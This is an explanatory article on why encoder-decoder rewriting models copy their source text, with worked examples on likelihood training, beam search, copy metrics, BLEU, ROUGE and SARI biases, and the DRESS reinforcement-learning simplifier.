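# Copying in sequence-to-sequence models: why they repeat their input and how training objectives counter it

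## How encoder-decoder models learn to rewrite text, and why copying pays

A sequence-to-sequence model is a neural network that takes in one text and produces another. People use such models to translate, summarize, paraphrase, correct grammar and simplify sentences. The input is called the source, the human-written text paired with it in the training data is the reference, and what the model produces is the output.

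A well-known fault of these models is that they often return the source with little or no change. Zhang and Lapata (2017) wrote in *Sentence Simplification with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a standard model trained to simplify sentences "learns to copy all too well at the expense of other rewrite operations". Rewrite operations include copying, deleting and substituting words, and splitting a sentence in two.

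Most research on unwanted copying dates from 2017 to 2022 and concerns encoder-decoder models. Decoder-only models such as GPT, which have no separate encoder for the source, have since taken over most general-purpose work, though *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) still credits encoder-decoders with advantages where input and output are clearly separate. Researchers also still build encoder-decoders. *T5Gemma 2* (2025) describes three new ones that start from the parameters of a decoder-only model, and *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) tests them beside much larger decoder-only systems. Copying has persisted too. *Rewrite to Translate, Translate to Reward* (2026) reports that models trained by ordinary fine-tuning on examples to reword sentences before machine translation left 75–90% of the sentences unchanged.

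### Encoder, decoder and attention

An editor might simplify "In 1883 the expedition encountered substantial difficulties" to "In 1883 the expedition had big problems". To model this rewrite, the encoder turns each source word into a vector, a list of numbers that also carries information about the neighbouring words. The decoder writes the output one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, but this example treats each word as one token. At each step, the decoder assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the source and the output so far. A decoding procedure picks one token, and the process repeats until it picks an end marker.

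The earliest encoder-decoders encoded the entire source as one fixed-length vector. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that this was a bottleneck for long sentences, so they introduced attention. At each step, the decoder scores every source position, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the source vectors. When the output so far reads "In 1883 the expedition had", most of the weight might fall on "substantial", so the sum mostly carries information about that word. In English-to-French translation, attention raised the BLEU score (a measure of overlap with the reference) from 17.82 to 26.75 for models trained on sentences of up to 50 words.

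Attention also made copying far easier. Gu, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *Incorporating Copying Mechanism in Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, trained models on strings of random symbols in which the correct output had to repeat a stretch of the input. When the stretch had to appear once, an encoder-decoder without attention got 3.3% of the test strings exactly right, one with attention got 69.4%, and a model with a purpose-built copying component got 93.7%. A decoder with attention therefore has ready access to the source word at each step, and training determines how often it outputs that word.

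### Likelihood training and decoding

The usual training method adjusts the model so that the reference becomes as probable as possible. For a source X and a reference with words y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss to minimize is

L = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁, X)

that is, the negative sum, over all positions t, of the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the reference word. A reference word with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with probability 0.1 adds about 2.3. Over many examples the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If editors keep "substantial" four times in ten, the best-fitting model gives it probability 0.40.

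The formula counts copied words the same as new ones, so a "the" that an editor kept counts as much as a "big" that the editor added. Zhang and Lapata found that 73% of the reference words in Newsela, a standard simplification dataset, come from the source.

In training, the model also predicts each word from the reference's earlier words, whereas in use it has no reference and must continue from its own output. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, call this mismatch exposure bias and warn that early errors can accumulate. In rewriting, it probably also encourages copying. After ten copied words, the decoder is continuing a prefix that, in the training data, came mostly from lightly edited sentences, which makes an eleventh copied word even more likely.

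Greedy decoding takes the most probable word at every step, which can miss the most probable sentence. Suppose the first word is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding chooses A and ends with an output of probability 0.30, while the best output starting with B has probability 0.36. Beam search reduces such errors by keeping the k most probable partial outputs at each step. In the translation experiments of *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014), k = 2 gave most of the benefit. Both procedures search for the single most probable output, which gives copying an advantage out of proportion to its frequency.

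### A worked example

Suppose the model has reached the word "substantial" and has learned exactly how often human editors choose each word there. Editors keep "substantial" 40% of the time and replace it with "big", "great", "major", "serious", "large" or "real" 10% of the time each. An edit is therefore more likely than a copy, by 0.60 to 0.40. But "substantial" is still four times as probable as any single replacement, so greedy decoding, which picks the most probable word, always copies it.

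In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) studied the same arithmetic in multiple-choice questions. Because probabilities add up to 1, different wordings of one answer take probability from each other, and an answer with few paraphrases has an advantage. In one of their examples, GPT-3 correctly ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" higher when the correct option is written "U.S. of A.". They consider the effect mostly harmless when a model writes freely, since any valid wording will do. In rewriting, however, the source word is one of the valid wordings, and it is the only one that makes no progress on the task.

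The same example can be extended to a sentence of 20 words. At every position the model gives the source word probability 0.73, and no single alternative has more than the remaining 0.27. The expected number of edits is 20 × 0.27 = 5.4, and the probability of a full copy is 0.73²⁰, or about 0.002. But each edit replaces a factor of 0.73 with one of at most 0.27, which divides the probability of the output by at least 2.7. The full copy is therefore the most probable output, and greedy decoding and beam search both return it. The table shows the case most favourable to editing, in which one alternative has the entire 0.27.

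| Number of edits | Probability of one particular output | Probability of all such outputs together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |
| 1 | 0.0007 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.20 |

One sentence in five would contain exactly five edits, but five edits can be placed among 20 words in 15,504 ways, and each placement would account for only a tiny share of sentences.

The calculation assumes that positions are independent, but the loss formula conditions every word on the ones before it. This dependence can favor either editing or copying. Once a decoder has written "the expedition ran", the word "into" is almost certain, so one unlikely word can make several further edits likely, and an edited sentence may become more probable than the copy. But an editor who leaves the first half of a sentence alone may well leave the second half alone too, which would raise the probability of the full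 copy above 0.002. The probability of keeping a word also isn't 0.73 everywhere. It is close to 1 for "the", while for a rare word it may be so low that one synonym is more probable, and then even greedy decoding makes the edit. The example therefore explains why models edit much less than people do, but it does not imply that they never edit.

### Three sources of copying

In the worked example, the fault could lie in the data, the decoding procedure, or the score researchers use to train or select a model, and each would need a different remedy.

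Training data can contain a great deal of copying. *Align and Shine* (2026) describes a simplification corpus that pairs Wikipedia sentences with sentences from Vikidia, an encyclopedia for children. Some Vikidia sentences repeat Wikipedia word for word, and the corpus excludes every pair with a similarity above 0.95 because such pairs would teach a model to copy. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) argue that this kind of contamination can make a degenerate output the most probable one even if the model makes no errors. In the 20-word example, however, only about one reference in 540 is a full copy, so removing full copies would leave nearly all the word-level copying in place.

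Decoding adds copying that the data do not contain. A model that fitted the 20-word example perfectly would make an average of 5.4 edits per sentence if it sampled words from its predicted probabilities, but none under greedy decoding. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, found a similar gap in translation. They drew 1,000 random samples per sentence from models for six language directions. The samples resembled human references fairly well in length and word statistics, while beam search outputs differed from the references. For Nepali and Sinhala, on text from outside the training domain, the beam search output appeared among the 1,000 samples for fewer than 9% of sentences. Eikema and Aziz conclude that decoding is partly responsible for faults that critics have blamed on likelihood training. *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural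 Machine Translation* (2021) adds that likelihood training does nothing to ensure that the most probable output is a good one.

Random sampling scored lower, though, with single samples reaching 25.9 on METEOR, another measure of overlap with the reference, against 29.4 for beam search on text from the training domain. Eikema and Aziz did better with a rule that picks the sample most similar, on average, to the other samples. That rule helps avoid outputs unlike anything else the model produces, but not necessarily copies. In the 20-word example, a copy shares 14.6 words with the average reference, more than any edited sentence does, so a rule based on word overlap would favour the copy too.

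The same property makes scores a source of copying in their own right. Choshen and Abend (2018), in *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification*, worked out when a system gains by leaving a phrase alone. Let p_detect be the probability that the phrase really contains an error, p_correct the probability that the system finds a valid correction, and p_coverage the probability that a valid correction appears among the references. Leaving the phrase unchanged is the better bet when

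p_correct × p_coverage < 1 − p_detect

Suppose a system is 80% sure that a phrase contains an error and has a 70% chance of producing a valid correction, but the references cover only a quarter of valid corrections. An edit then earns credit with probability 0.175 (0.70 × 0.25), while leaving the phrase unchanged earns credit with probability 0.20, so the system scores better by not editing, even though the phrase is very probably wrong.

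References usually cover only a small share of a sentence's valid simplifications. From 2,500 crowdsourced simplifications of 47 sentences, Choshen and Abend estimated that an average sentence has about 2,600 valid simplifications, and that the 111 or so most common account for only 42% of what people would write. They also tested whether more references reduce the bias, by picking the highest-scoring of a neural simplifier's top 12 outputs for each sentence. With one reference, this left 50 sentences unchanged, and with eight it left 29. They did not retrain the simplifier, so the result is more direct evidence of which outputs score well than of what a model would learn from the score.

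### When copying is right

Much copying is correct. The editor of the expedition sentence should not change "1883", and "the" has no simpler replacement. Gu and colleagues built their copying component because models handled names and dates badly, especially words outside the vocabulary, which an ordinary decoder cannot produce.

Rewriting every sentence can give worse results than leaving the text unchanged. In *Rewrite to Translate, Translate to Reward*, a large language model was told to paraphrase each sentence before translation. It changed every sentence, and almost every translation system produced worse results than it did without rewriting. By contrast, a rewriter trained by reinforcement learning left one already fluent sentence alone except for a British spelling. Current language models can also delete too much. In *Edit Policy-Aligned Text Simplification* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter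 Qwen model prompted to simplify whole documents from Newsela had a deletion rate of 72.4%, against 48.2% in the human versions. A low copy rate is therefore poor evidence of good rewriting, and a remedy for copying has to be selective about which words it changes.

### Training on a reward

Policy-gradient training, a form of reinforcement learning, replaces the word-by-word comparison with a score for the whole output. The model samples an output Ŷ from its own probabilities, and a reward function gives it a score r(Ŷ). Training then changes the model's parameters in proportion to (r(Ŷ) − b) × Σₜ ∇ log P(ŷₜ | ŷ₁…ŷₜ₋₁, X), where ∇ is the direction of change that makes a sampled word more probable, and b, the baseline, is an estimate of the expected reward. If the baseline is 0.5, a sample with reward 0.7 becomes more probable and a sample with reward 0.3 becomes less probable. The reward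 can be any number a program can compute, including BLEU, and training on the model's own outputs removes exposure bias. Ranzato and colleagues could not make REINFORCE, the standard algorithm, work from randomly initialized parameters, because a vocabulary of about 10,000 words allows far too many possible sequences. They therefore trained with the likelihood loss first and then applied REINFORCE, at first only to the last few words of each output.

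That starting point matters because a model that already copies heavily will sample few substantial edits, and the reward can only reinforce what the model samples. A model does best on likelihood when it matches the full distribution of human edits, whereas expected reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output. Training on reward can therefore remove the advantage that decoding gives to copying, provided the reward ranks a good edit above the copy. If the copy ranks first, the model will copy more consistently than it did after likelihood training.

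## How copying is measured, and how much of it datasets contain

The usual metrics for rewriting give very different scores to an unchanged sentence, and the common measures of copying can rank the same two outputs in opposite orders.

Two short rewrites show how. In the expedition sentence, the editor kept "In 1883 the expedition" and replaced "encountered substantial difficulties" with "had big problems". In the second, the editor changed "The very old ship slowly departed the small northern harbour early on Monday" to "The ship left the harbour on Monday", replacing one word and deleting six others scattered through the sentence.

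### Measures of copying

The simplest measure is the copy rate. Song, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling the Amount of Verbatim Copying in Abstractive Summarization*, define it as the percentage of the output's n-grams that also appear in the source, where an n-gram is a run of n consecutive words:

copy rate(n) = (output n-grams that occur in the source) / (all output n-grams)

For single words, the ship output has a copy rate of 6/7, or 86%, and the expedition output 4/7, or 57%. For pairs of words, the expedition output has the higher rate. Three of its six pairs appear in its source (50%), compared with only one of six, "on Monday", for the ship output (17%). The ship output shares no run of three words with its source, because a deletion breaks every run that spans it. Song and colleagues also average the rates for runs of one to four words, which gives 26% for the ship output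 and 43% for the expedition output.

Kryściński, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization*, count new wording instead, and count each distinct n-gram once:

novelty(n) = (distinct output n-grams absent from the source) / (distinct output n-grams)

Novelty can therefore differ slightly from 100% minus the copy rate. The ship output has seven words, one of which is new, but "the" occurs twice, so there are only six distinct words and the novelty is 1/6 (17%) rather than 1/7 (14%).

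A third approach looks for copied fragments of any length. Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018) devised it for *Newsroom*, a dataset of 1.3 million news articles with summaries from 38 publishers. Their procedure reads the summary from left to right. At each position it takes the longest run of words that also occurs in the article, records that run as a fragment, and continues after it. If no run matches, it moves on by one word. With |f| for the length of a fragment and |S| for the length of the summary, the two measures are

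coverage = (1/|S|) × Σ |f|

density = (1/|S|) × Σ |f|²

Coverage is the share of words that belong to some fragment, which equals the copy rate for single words. Density is the average length of the fragment that each word belongs to, with new words counted as zero. The ship output breaks into "The", "ship", "the", "harbour" and "on Monday", so its density is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 4)/7 = 1.14. The expedition output has a single fragment of four words, so its density is 16/7 = 2.29. An exact copy has a density equal to its length.

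None of these measures counts deletions, because deleted words do not appear in the output. Zhang and Lapata therefore also used translation error rate (TER), a machine translation metric. TER is the smallest number of insertions, deletions, substitutions and shifts (moving a phrase elsewhere) needed to turn one text into another, divided by the length of the text. The expedition rewrite takes three substitutions, and the ship rewrite takes one substitution and six deletions. Dividing by the length of the source gives 0.43 for the expedition rewrite and 0.54 for the ship rewrite.

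For translation, Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) needed a way to find training pairs whose "translation" is really the source sentence again. In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, they call a pair a copy if

|words in both texts| / |words in either text| ≥ 0.5

leaving out punctuation and numbers. The ship pair scores 5/13 = 0.38 and the expedition pair 3/9 = 0.33, so neither qualifies. The threshold suits translation, where the two sides should share few words, but it would be too low for simplification. Two sentences of equal length, with no repeated words, reach 0.5 as soon as they share two thirds of their words. At the 73% copy rate of Newsela, such a pair would score 0.57 and count as a copy despite perfectly good edits.

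| Measure | Expedition | Ship |
|---|---|---|
| Copy rate, single words (= coverage) | 57% | 86% |
| Copy rate, two-word runs | 50% | 17% |
| Copy rate, four-word runs | 25% | 0% |
| Novelty, single words | 43% | 17% |
| Novelty, two-word runs | 50% | 83% |
| Density | 2.29 | 1.14 |
| TER from source to output | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Shared words / all words | 0.33 | 0.38 |

Which measure to use depends on why copying is a problem. The copy rate for single words shows when a text simplifier has failed to replace a word such as "substantial". Density or the copy rate for long n-grams is more useful to a publisher worried about copyright, because the concern is long runs of copied words. Song and colleagues cite an EU standard that treats 11 or more consecutive words as an author's protected creation.

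### How much people copy

The table below shows how much copying occurs in human-written text. It draws partly on two papers not mentioned earlier. *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models* (Goyal, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared several summarization datasets, including XSum, which pairs news articles with one-sentence summaries. *On the Copying Behaviors of Pre-Training for Neural Machine Translation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) counted copied words in WMT'14, a standard collection of translation data.

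| Human-written text | Measure | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsela simplifications | Share of words copied from the source, no formula given | 73% | Zhang and Lapata |
| Wikipedia-based simplifications | Same as above | 83% | Zhang and Lapata |
| Gigaword and Newsroom headlines | Words found in the article's first sentence, against new words | About 2 to 1 | Song and colleagues |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | Novelty, single words | 13.55% | Kryściński and colleagues |
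| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | Novelty, four-word runs | 80.02% | Kryściński and colleagues |
| XSum summaries | Share of summaries with high n-gram overlap | Negligible | Goyal and colleagues |
| WMT'14 training data, English to German and French | Share of pairs with word overlap of at least 50% | 1.1% to 2.0% | Ott and colleagues |
| WMT'14 test data, English to German | Share of words that also occur in the source, without punctuation | 8.5% | Liu and colleagues |

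The first two rows are directly comparable, since Zhang and Lapata presumably counted both in the same way. The headline row works out to a copy rate of about 67% for single words, close to Newsela's 73%. Both datasets use one sentence as the source, but the six-point gap means little without Zhang and Lapata's formula.

Zhang and Lapata's edit counts provide a check on the 73%. In the Newsela test set, the reference averages 12.7 tokens, and producing it from the source takes an average of 10.26 deletions, 3.44 substitutions, 0.40 insertions and 0.73 shifts. The average source must then have about 22.6 tokens. Substitutions and insertions account for 3.84 of the reference's 12.7 tokens, so the other 8.9, or 70%, come from the source, which is close to the 73%. Although most of the reference is copied, those 8.9 tokens are only 39% of the source. The test set uses the simplest available version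 of each sentence, so training pairs probably involve fewer deletions.

Word overlap can overstate copying when the source is long, because a long text contains most common words anyway. In CNN/Daily Mail, which pairs news articles with bullet-point summaries, 86% of the distinct words in the summaries also occur in the article. That share is higher than in any of the simplification data, but the comparison is misleading because news articles are long, averaging 659 words in the Newsroom dataset. *A Large-Scale Multi-Document Summarization Dataset from the Wikipedia Current Events Portal* (2020) shows the same effect in summaries that each cover a cluster of articles. The share of a summary's words found in its cluster rises as the cluster grows, even though the summary stays the same. Long copied runs are nevertheless less common in this dataset than in MultiNews, another multi-document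 dataset.

Longer n-grams are less likely to match by chance. Only 20% of the distinct four-word sequences in CNN/Daily Mail summaries appear in the article, so by this measure the summaries are mostly new wording. They are still extractive for news summaries, as Grusky and colleagues found higher coverage and density in CNN/Daily Mail than in the two older summarization collections they examined or at any publisher in Newsroom. Text preparation also changes the numbers slightly. Kryściński and colleagues measured a single-word novelty of 14.40% in a version of CNN/Daily Mail with names replaced by placeholders, compared with 13.55% when the names were kept.

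The two translation rows measure different things. Ott and colleagues counted copied sentence pairs, nearly all of which are presumably errors in data collected from the web. Even the low figure of 1.1% would mean about 50,000 faulty pairs among the 4.5 million for English and German. Liu and colleagues counted copied words in professionally prepared references, where most copying is correct. Proper nouns make up 5.7 points of their 8.5%, prepositions 1.1 and numerals 0.8.

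Ott and colleagues also write that the test sets never contain copies, but Liu and colleagues found nine sentences among 3,003 in which more than half of the words overlap. These may well be short sentences made up mostly of names. To separate good copying from bad, Liu and colleagues propose a copying error rate, the share of copied words that do not occur in the reference. If a system returned the expedition sentence unchanged, its copying error rate would be 3/7, or 43%.

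### What a copy earns under BLEU and ROUGE

BLEU, the usual score for translation, is based on precision. For each n from 1 to 4, pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference, with no n-gram credited more often than the reference contains it. The score is

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference and falls below 1 if it is shorter. For a whole test set, BLEU adds up the n-gram counts of all sentences before dividing, as the documentation of NLTK, a Python toolkit for language processing, explains. A score for one sentence is still useful as an illustration.

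Suppose a system returns the expedition sentence unchanged, and the reference is "In 1883 the expedition had big problems". The precisions are 4/7, 3/6, 2/5 and 1/4, and BLEU is 41.1 out of 100. If the system instead writes "In 1883 the expedition faced serious trouble", the precisions are the same, because none of its new words is in the reference. This good simplification therefore scores no higher than the copy. "In 1883 the expedition encountered no difficulties" also scores 41.1, although it reverses the meaning. Because simplifications usually share many words with their sources, *Revisiting non-English Text Simplification* (2023) includes the unchanged source as a baseline and notes that it gets high BLEU scores.

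ROUGE, the usual score for summaries, also counts overlap with the reference. ROUGE-1 uses single words, ROUGE-2 uses pairs, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. Researchers usually report F1, which combines precision P (the share of the output that matches) and recall R (the share of the reference that matches):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

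The copied expedition sentence gets 57.1, 50.0 and 57.1 on the three versions.

Copying an entire news article, by contrast, scores badly. Newsroom articles average 658.6 words and their summaries 26.7, and at those lengths ROUGE-1 could not exceed 7.8 even if the article contained every word of the summary. Grusky and colleagues found that copying only the first three sentences of each article scores 30.5 on Newsroom, higher than any of the summarizers they trained. That score depends heavily on the reference summaries, ranging from 53.1 on the most extractive subset to 13.7 on the most abstractive.

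Human raters also liked the opening sentences, and no summarizer got better ratings. They liked text pieced together from copied fragments much less. Grusky and colleagues built an artificial system that looks up the human summary and joins only the fragments of it that also occur in the article. It reaches a ROUGE-1 of 88.5, yet raters placed it below most of the other systems. ROUGE alone is therefore a poor measure of the quality of copied text.

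### SARI

SARI, a score for simplification, compares the output with both the source and the reference. It has three parts:

- **Add:** n-grams in the output but not in the source. They are correct if the reference contains them.
- **Keep:** n-grams in both the source and the output. They are correct if the reference contains them.
- **Delete:** n-grams in the source but not in the output. They are correct if the reference lacks them.

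Precision is the share of a system's additions, for example, that are correct, and recall is the share of the reference's additions that the system made. In the original definition,

SARI = (F1 for add + F1 for keep + precision for delete) / 3

with each part averaged over n = 1 to 4.

For the copied expedition sentence, the precision of keeping is 4/7, 3/6, 2/5 and 1/4 for the four values of n. Recall is 1 throughout, since the copy keeps everything the reference keeps. The F1 values are 0.73, 0.67, 0.57 and 0.40, which average 59.1 on a scale of 100. The copy adds nothing, so it gets 0 for addition. It also deletes nothing, so its precision for deletion is 0/0, which is undefined.

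Programmers have to choose a value for 0/0. The original code counts it as 0, which gives the copy a SARI of 19.7. Hugging Face's *SARI metric*, a ready-made implementation, counts it as 1 so that an output identical to the reference gets full marks. This also gives an exact copy of the source 100 for deletion and a SARI of 53.0. Counting 0/0 as 1 therefore adds 33.3 points for every sentence that a system returns unchanged. Some papers, including *Revisiting non-English Text Simplification*, use F1 for deletion as well. The copy then gets 0 for deletion again, because it makes none of the reference's deletions.

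The next table compares the copy with other outputs, using precision for deletion. All of them begin "In 1883 the expedition".

| Rest of the output | BLEU | Keep | Delete | Add | SARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| encountered substantial difficulties (exact copy) | 41.1 | 59.1 | 0 or 100 | 0 | 19.7 or 53.0 |
| encountered substantial | 43.0 | 67.9 | 100 | 0 | 56.0 |
| encountered no difficulties | 41.1 | 78.1 | 100 | 0 | 59.4 |
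| faced serious trouble | 41.1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 66.7 |
| had big problems (reference) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

SARI, unlike BLEU, ranks the good simplification above the copy. But it also ranks two bad outputs above the copy, a sentence that breaks off before its last word and one that means the opposite of the source. This is partly because SARI scores deletion by precision, so a single correct deletion is enough for a perfect deletion score. Using F1 for deletion instead lowers their scores to 39.3 and 50.2, still far above the copy's 19.7. *Revisiting non-English Text Simplification* reports the same weakness on real data, where cutting the last 20% of the words from every sentence produces a high SARI score because it balances keeping and deleting.

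SARI's addition score does little to correct this, since even people score poorly on it. In *Text Simplification by Tagging* (2021), human-written simplifications reach a SARI of only 44.89, the average of 65.73 for keeping, 58.76 for deleting and 10.17 for adding. A sentence can be simplified in thousands of valid ways, so one person's new words seldom match another's. A system can therefore raise its SARI much more by choosing better what to keep and delete than by finding better words.

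Comparing SARI scores across papers also requires care, because researchers can compute them differently. Zhang and Lapata computed SARI over the whole test set and got 39.96 for the published output of an older system, whereas its developers had scored each sentence separately and reported 37.91. This two-point difference is as large as many reported improvements.

### SARI and human ratings

Wei Xu and colleagues introduced SARI in 2016 and found that it correlates with human judgements of simplicity but tracks fluency less well than BLEU does. They designed it mainly for simplification by rewording, and it has no component that directly credits splitting a long sentence in two.

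A year later, Zhang and Lapata reported both SARI and human ratings on a five-point scale, which allows a further test. On Newsela, the five systems they compared rank in nearly the same order by SARI as by rated simplicity. The system with the lowest SARI (15.77) also has the lowest simplicity rating (2.09). Hybrid, which relies heavily on deletion, has the highest SARI (30.00). Raters found its output about as simple as the best of the others, but gave it the lowest ratings for fluency (2.70) and for preserving the meaning (2.51).

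On the larger of their two Wikipedia test sets, the agreement on simplicity disappears as well:

| System | SARI | Rated simplicity |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax-based translation, tuned on SARI | 39.96 | 2.77 |
| Phrase-based translation | 38.56 | 2.70 |
| Zhang and Lapata's own model | 37.27 | 3.42 |
| Hybrid | 31.40 | 3.52 |

The two systems with the highest SARI produced the least simple output. A likely reason is that the human-written references in this test set are not very simple themselves. Raters gave them only 2.86 for simplicity, against 3.42 for those in Newsela. SARI is higher when a system's edits match those of the reference writers, so a system that simplifies more than they did loses points. Four or five systems are too few to estimate a correlation, but they show that a higher SARI can go with output that readers find harder.

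## Sentence simplification with a three-part reward (2017)

Zhang and Lapata proposed DRESS (Deep REinforcement Sentence Simplification) as a remedy for copying, aiming for "a wider variety of rewrite operations". DRESS begins as an ordinary encoder-decoder with attention and then trains on a reward for output that is simple, fluent and close in meaning to the source. It returned fewer sentences unchanged, and human raters found its output simpler. But most of the change came from deleting more words, and the model replaced fewer words than it had before the reward training.

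Zhang and Lapata trained and tested on three datasets. Newsela consists of news articles that professional editors rewrote for children at four reading levels, and it supplied 94,208 training pairs. WikiSmall (89,042 pairs) and WikiLarge (296,402 pairs) match sentences from ordinary English Wikipedia with sentences from Simple English Wikipedia. Most of this matching was automatic, so some pairs are wrong. From Newsela, Zhang and Lapata left out pairs from most neighbouring reading levels because the two sentences were too similar. The plain model used for comparison below was therefore already trained on data with some of the near-copies removed.

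### The reward

For an output Ŷ, the reward is a weighted sum of three scores:

r(Ŷ) = 1 × rS + 0.25 × rR + 0.5 × rF

where rS stands for simplicity, rR for relevance (closeness to the source) and rF for fluency. Zhang and Lapata tuned the weights on Newsela and kept them for the two Wikipedia datasets.

The simplicity score uses SARI twice:

rS = β × SARI(X, Ŷ, Y) + (1 − β) × SARI(X, Y, Ŷ)

Here X is the source and Y the reference. The first SARI term is the usual one. The second swaps the output and the reference, so it scores the reference against the model's output. Zhang and Lapata added it because most training sentences have only one reference, often a noisy one, and ordinary SARI would reward the model for reproducing words that don't belong in the reference. They reasoned that the swapped score shows how good the reference is, provided the model's output is reasonable. The paper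 gives β as 0.1, so the swapped term has nine tenths of the weight in the simplicity score.

For relevance, a separate network turns the source and the output into one vector each, and rR is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The network learned to do this by compressing sentences into single vectors and reconstructing them. An exact copy has the same vector as its source, so it gets the maximum relevance of 1, and rewarding relevance alone would teach the model to copy. The low weight on relevance limits this effect, since a gain of 0.1 in simplicity outweighs a loss of just under 0.4 in relevance.

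Fluency is the average probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that a language model gives to each word of the output:

rF = exp( (1/|Ŷ|) × Σ log P(ŷᵢ | ŷ₁…ŷᵢ₋₁) )

The language model learned only from simple sentences, so it should assign a higher probability to "big problems" than to "substantial difficulties", and the fluency reward can therefore discourage copying. The effect is probably small, since doubling the average probability from 1 in 50 to 1 in 25 adds only 0.01 to the total reward. Zhang and Lapata did not test the three parts separately, but judging by these amounts, simplicity seems to have dominated.

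### What swapping does to SARI

Swapping the output and the reference changes less of SARI than one might expect. For additions, the swap turns precision into recall and recall into precision, and F1, which treats the two alike, stays the same. Keeping works the same way. Deletion doesn't, because SARI scores it by precision alone, and the swap turns precision into recall, the share of the reference's deletions that the model also made. With a single reference, and leaving repeated words aside, the simplicity score is therefore

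rS = (F1 for add + F1 for keep + 0.1 × precision for delete + 0.9 × recall for delete) / 3

The original SARI leaves recall out on purpose. Xu, Napoles and colleagues (2016), who introduced the score in *Optimizing Statistical Machine Translation for Text Simplification*, explain that deleting too much hurts readability far more than deleting too little. A cautious model can have high precision, but high recall requires deleting a lot. Weighting recall nine to one therefore removes most of their safeguard, although the score for keeping still falls when the model deletes a word that the editor kept. (All this assumes that the training code followed the published definition. Some implementations use F1 for deletion too, and then the swap would change nothing.)

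The ship sentence shows the size of the effect. The source is "The very old ship slowly departed the small northern harbour early on Monday", and the reference is "The ship left the harbour on Monday". The reference drops six of the 13 words (46%), close to the average in the Newsela test set. The table gives the scores of five possible outputs, with 0/0 counted as 0, following Xu and colleagues.

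| Output | SARI | Swapped SARI | Simplicity reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 6.2 | 6.2 | 0.06 |
| Copy with "exited" for "departed" | 40.1 | 15.0 | 0.18 |
| Copy with "left" for "departed" | 50.8 | 25.7 | 0.28 |
| The ship departed the harbour | 40.2 | 41.1 | 0.41 |
| The ship departed the harbour on Monday | 57.4 | 55.5 | 0.56 |

The copy ranks last, as it should. But ordinary SARI scores the output with "left" above the one that loses the date, and the reward reverses that order. The model is also much more likely to match the editor's deletions than the editor's new words. The output with "exited" gets no credit for addition and scores above the copy only because it removes "departed".

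### Training

Zhang and Lapata's released code first trains the plain encoder-decoder with the usual likelihood loss. It then trains the language model and the sentence-vector network, and finally trains the encoder-decoder on the reward.

For this last step they used REINFORCE, with one sampled output per source sentence. The baseline was a small regression model that estimated the expected reward at each word from the decoder's current state and the part of the source it was attending to.

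They also adapted the gradual schedule of Ranzato and colleagues. At first, the model trains by likelihood on the first 24 tokens of each reference and by REINFORCE on the rest. Every two epochs (passes through the training data), the likelihood part shrinks by three tokens, and training ends when it reaches zero. *EditNTS* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2019), a later paper on simplification, reports that simplified sentences in the Newsela training data average 15.9 tokens. A sentence of that length has no REINFORCE part until the likelihood part has shrunk to 15 tokens, which takes six epochs.

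The schedule keeps the model from sampling nonsense early on, but it does not identify which edits raised the reward. Every word in a sampled sentence gets credit according to the score of the whole sentence. *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (2016) criticizes Ranzato and colleagues' method for this and reports that the method is very sensitive to the schedule. In simplification, a sample with five good deletions and one bad substitution may well score above expectation, and training then makes the bad substitution more probable too.

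### Results against the plain model

DRESS had a higher SARI than the plain model on all three datasets. The table also shows BLEU and FKGL, a readability formula that gives an American school grade, so lower means easier. The last column, from Dong and colleagues, is the share of test sentences that came back unchanged. They list the plain model as NTS, but its SARI matches that of Zhang and Lapata's plain model to the second decimal on every dataset, so the outputs are almost certainly the same.

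| Dataset | Model | SARI | BLEU | FKGL | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsela | Plain | 24.12 | 21.70 | 5.11 | 16.25% |
| Newsela | DRESS | 27.37 | 23.21 | 4.13 | 11.98% |
| WikiSmall | Plain | 13.61 | 47.93 | 11.35 | 36.00% |
| WikiSmall | DRESS | 27.48 | 34.53 | 7.48 | 11.00% |
| WikiLarge | Plain | 35.66 | 88.85 | 8.41 | 43.45% |
| WikiLarge | DRESS | 37.08 | 77.18 | 6.58 | 22.28% |

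The reward reduced parroting by about a quarter on Newsela, by half on WikiLarge and by more than two thirds on WikiSmall. DRESS still left more sentences unchanged than people did. The human references are identical to the source in none of the Newsela test pairs, 3% of the WikiSmall pairs and about 16% of the WikiLarge pairs.

Some of the fall in BLEU on the Wikipedia datasets is due to less copying. WikiLarge has eight references per test sentence, all fairly close to the source, so a model that returns 43% of its sentences unchanged can reach a BLEU of 88.85. On Newsela, where the references differ more from the source, BLEU went up slightly.

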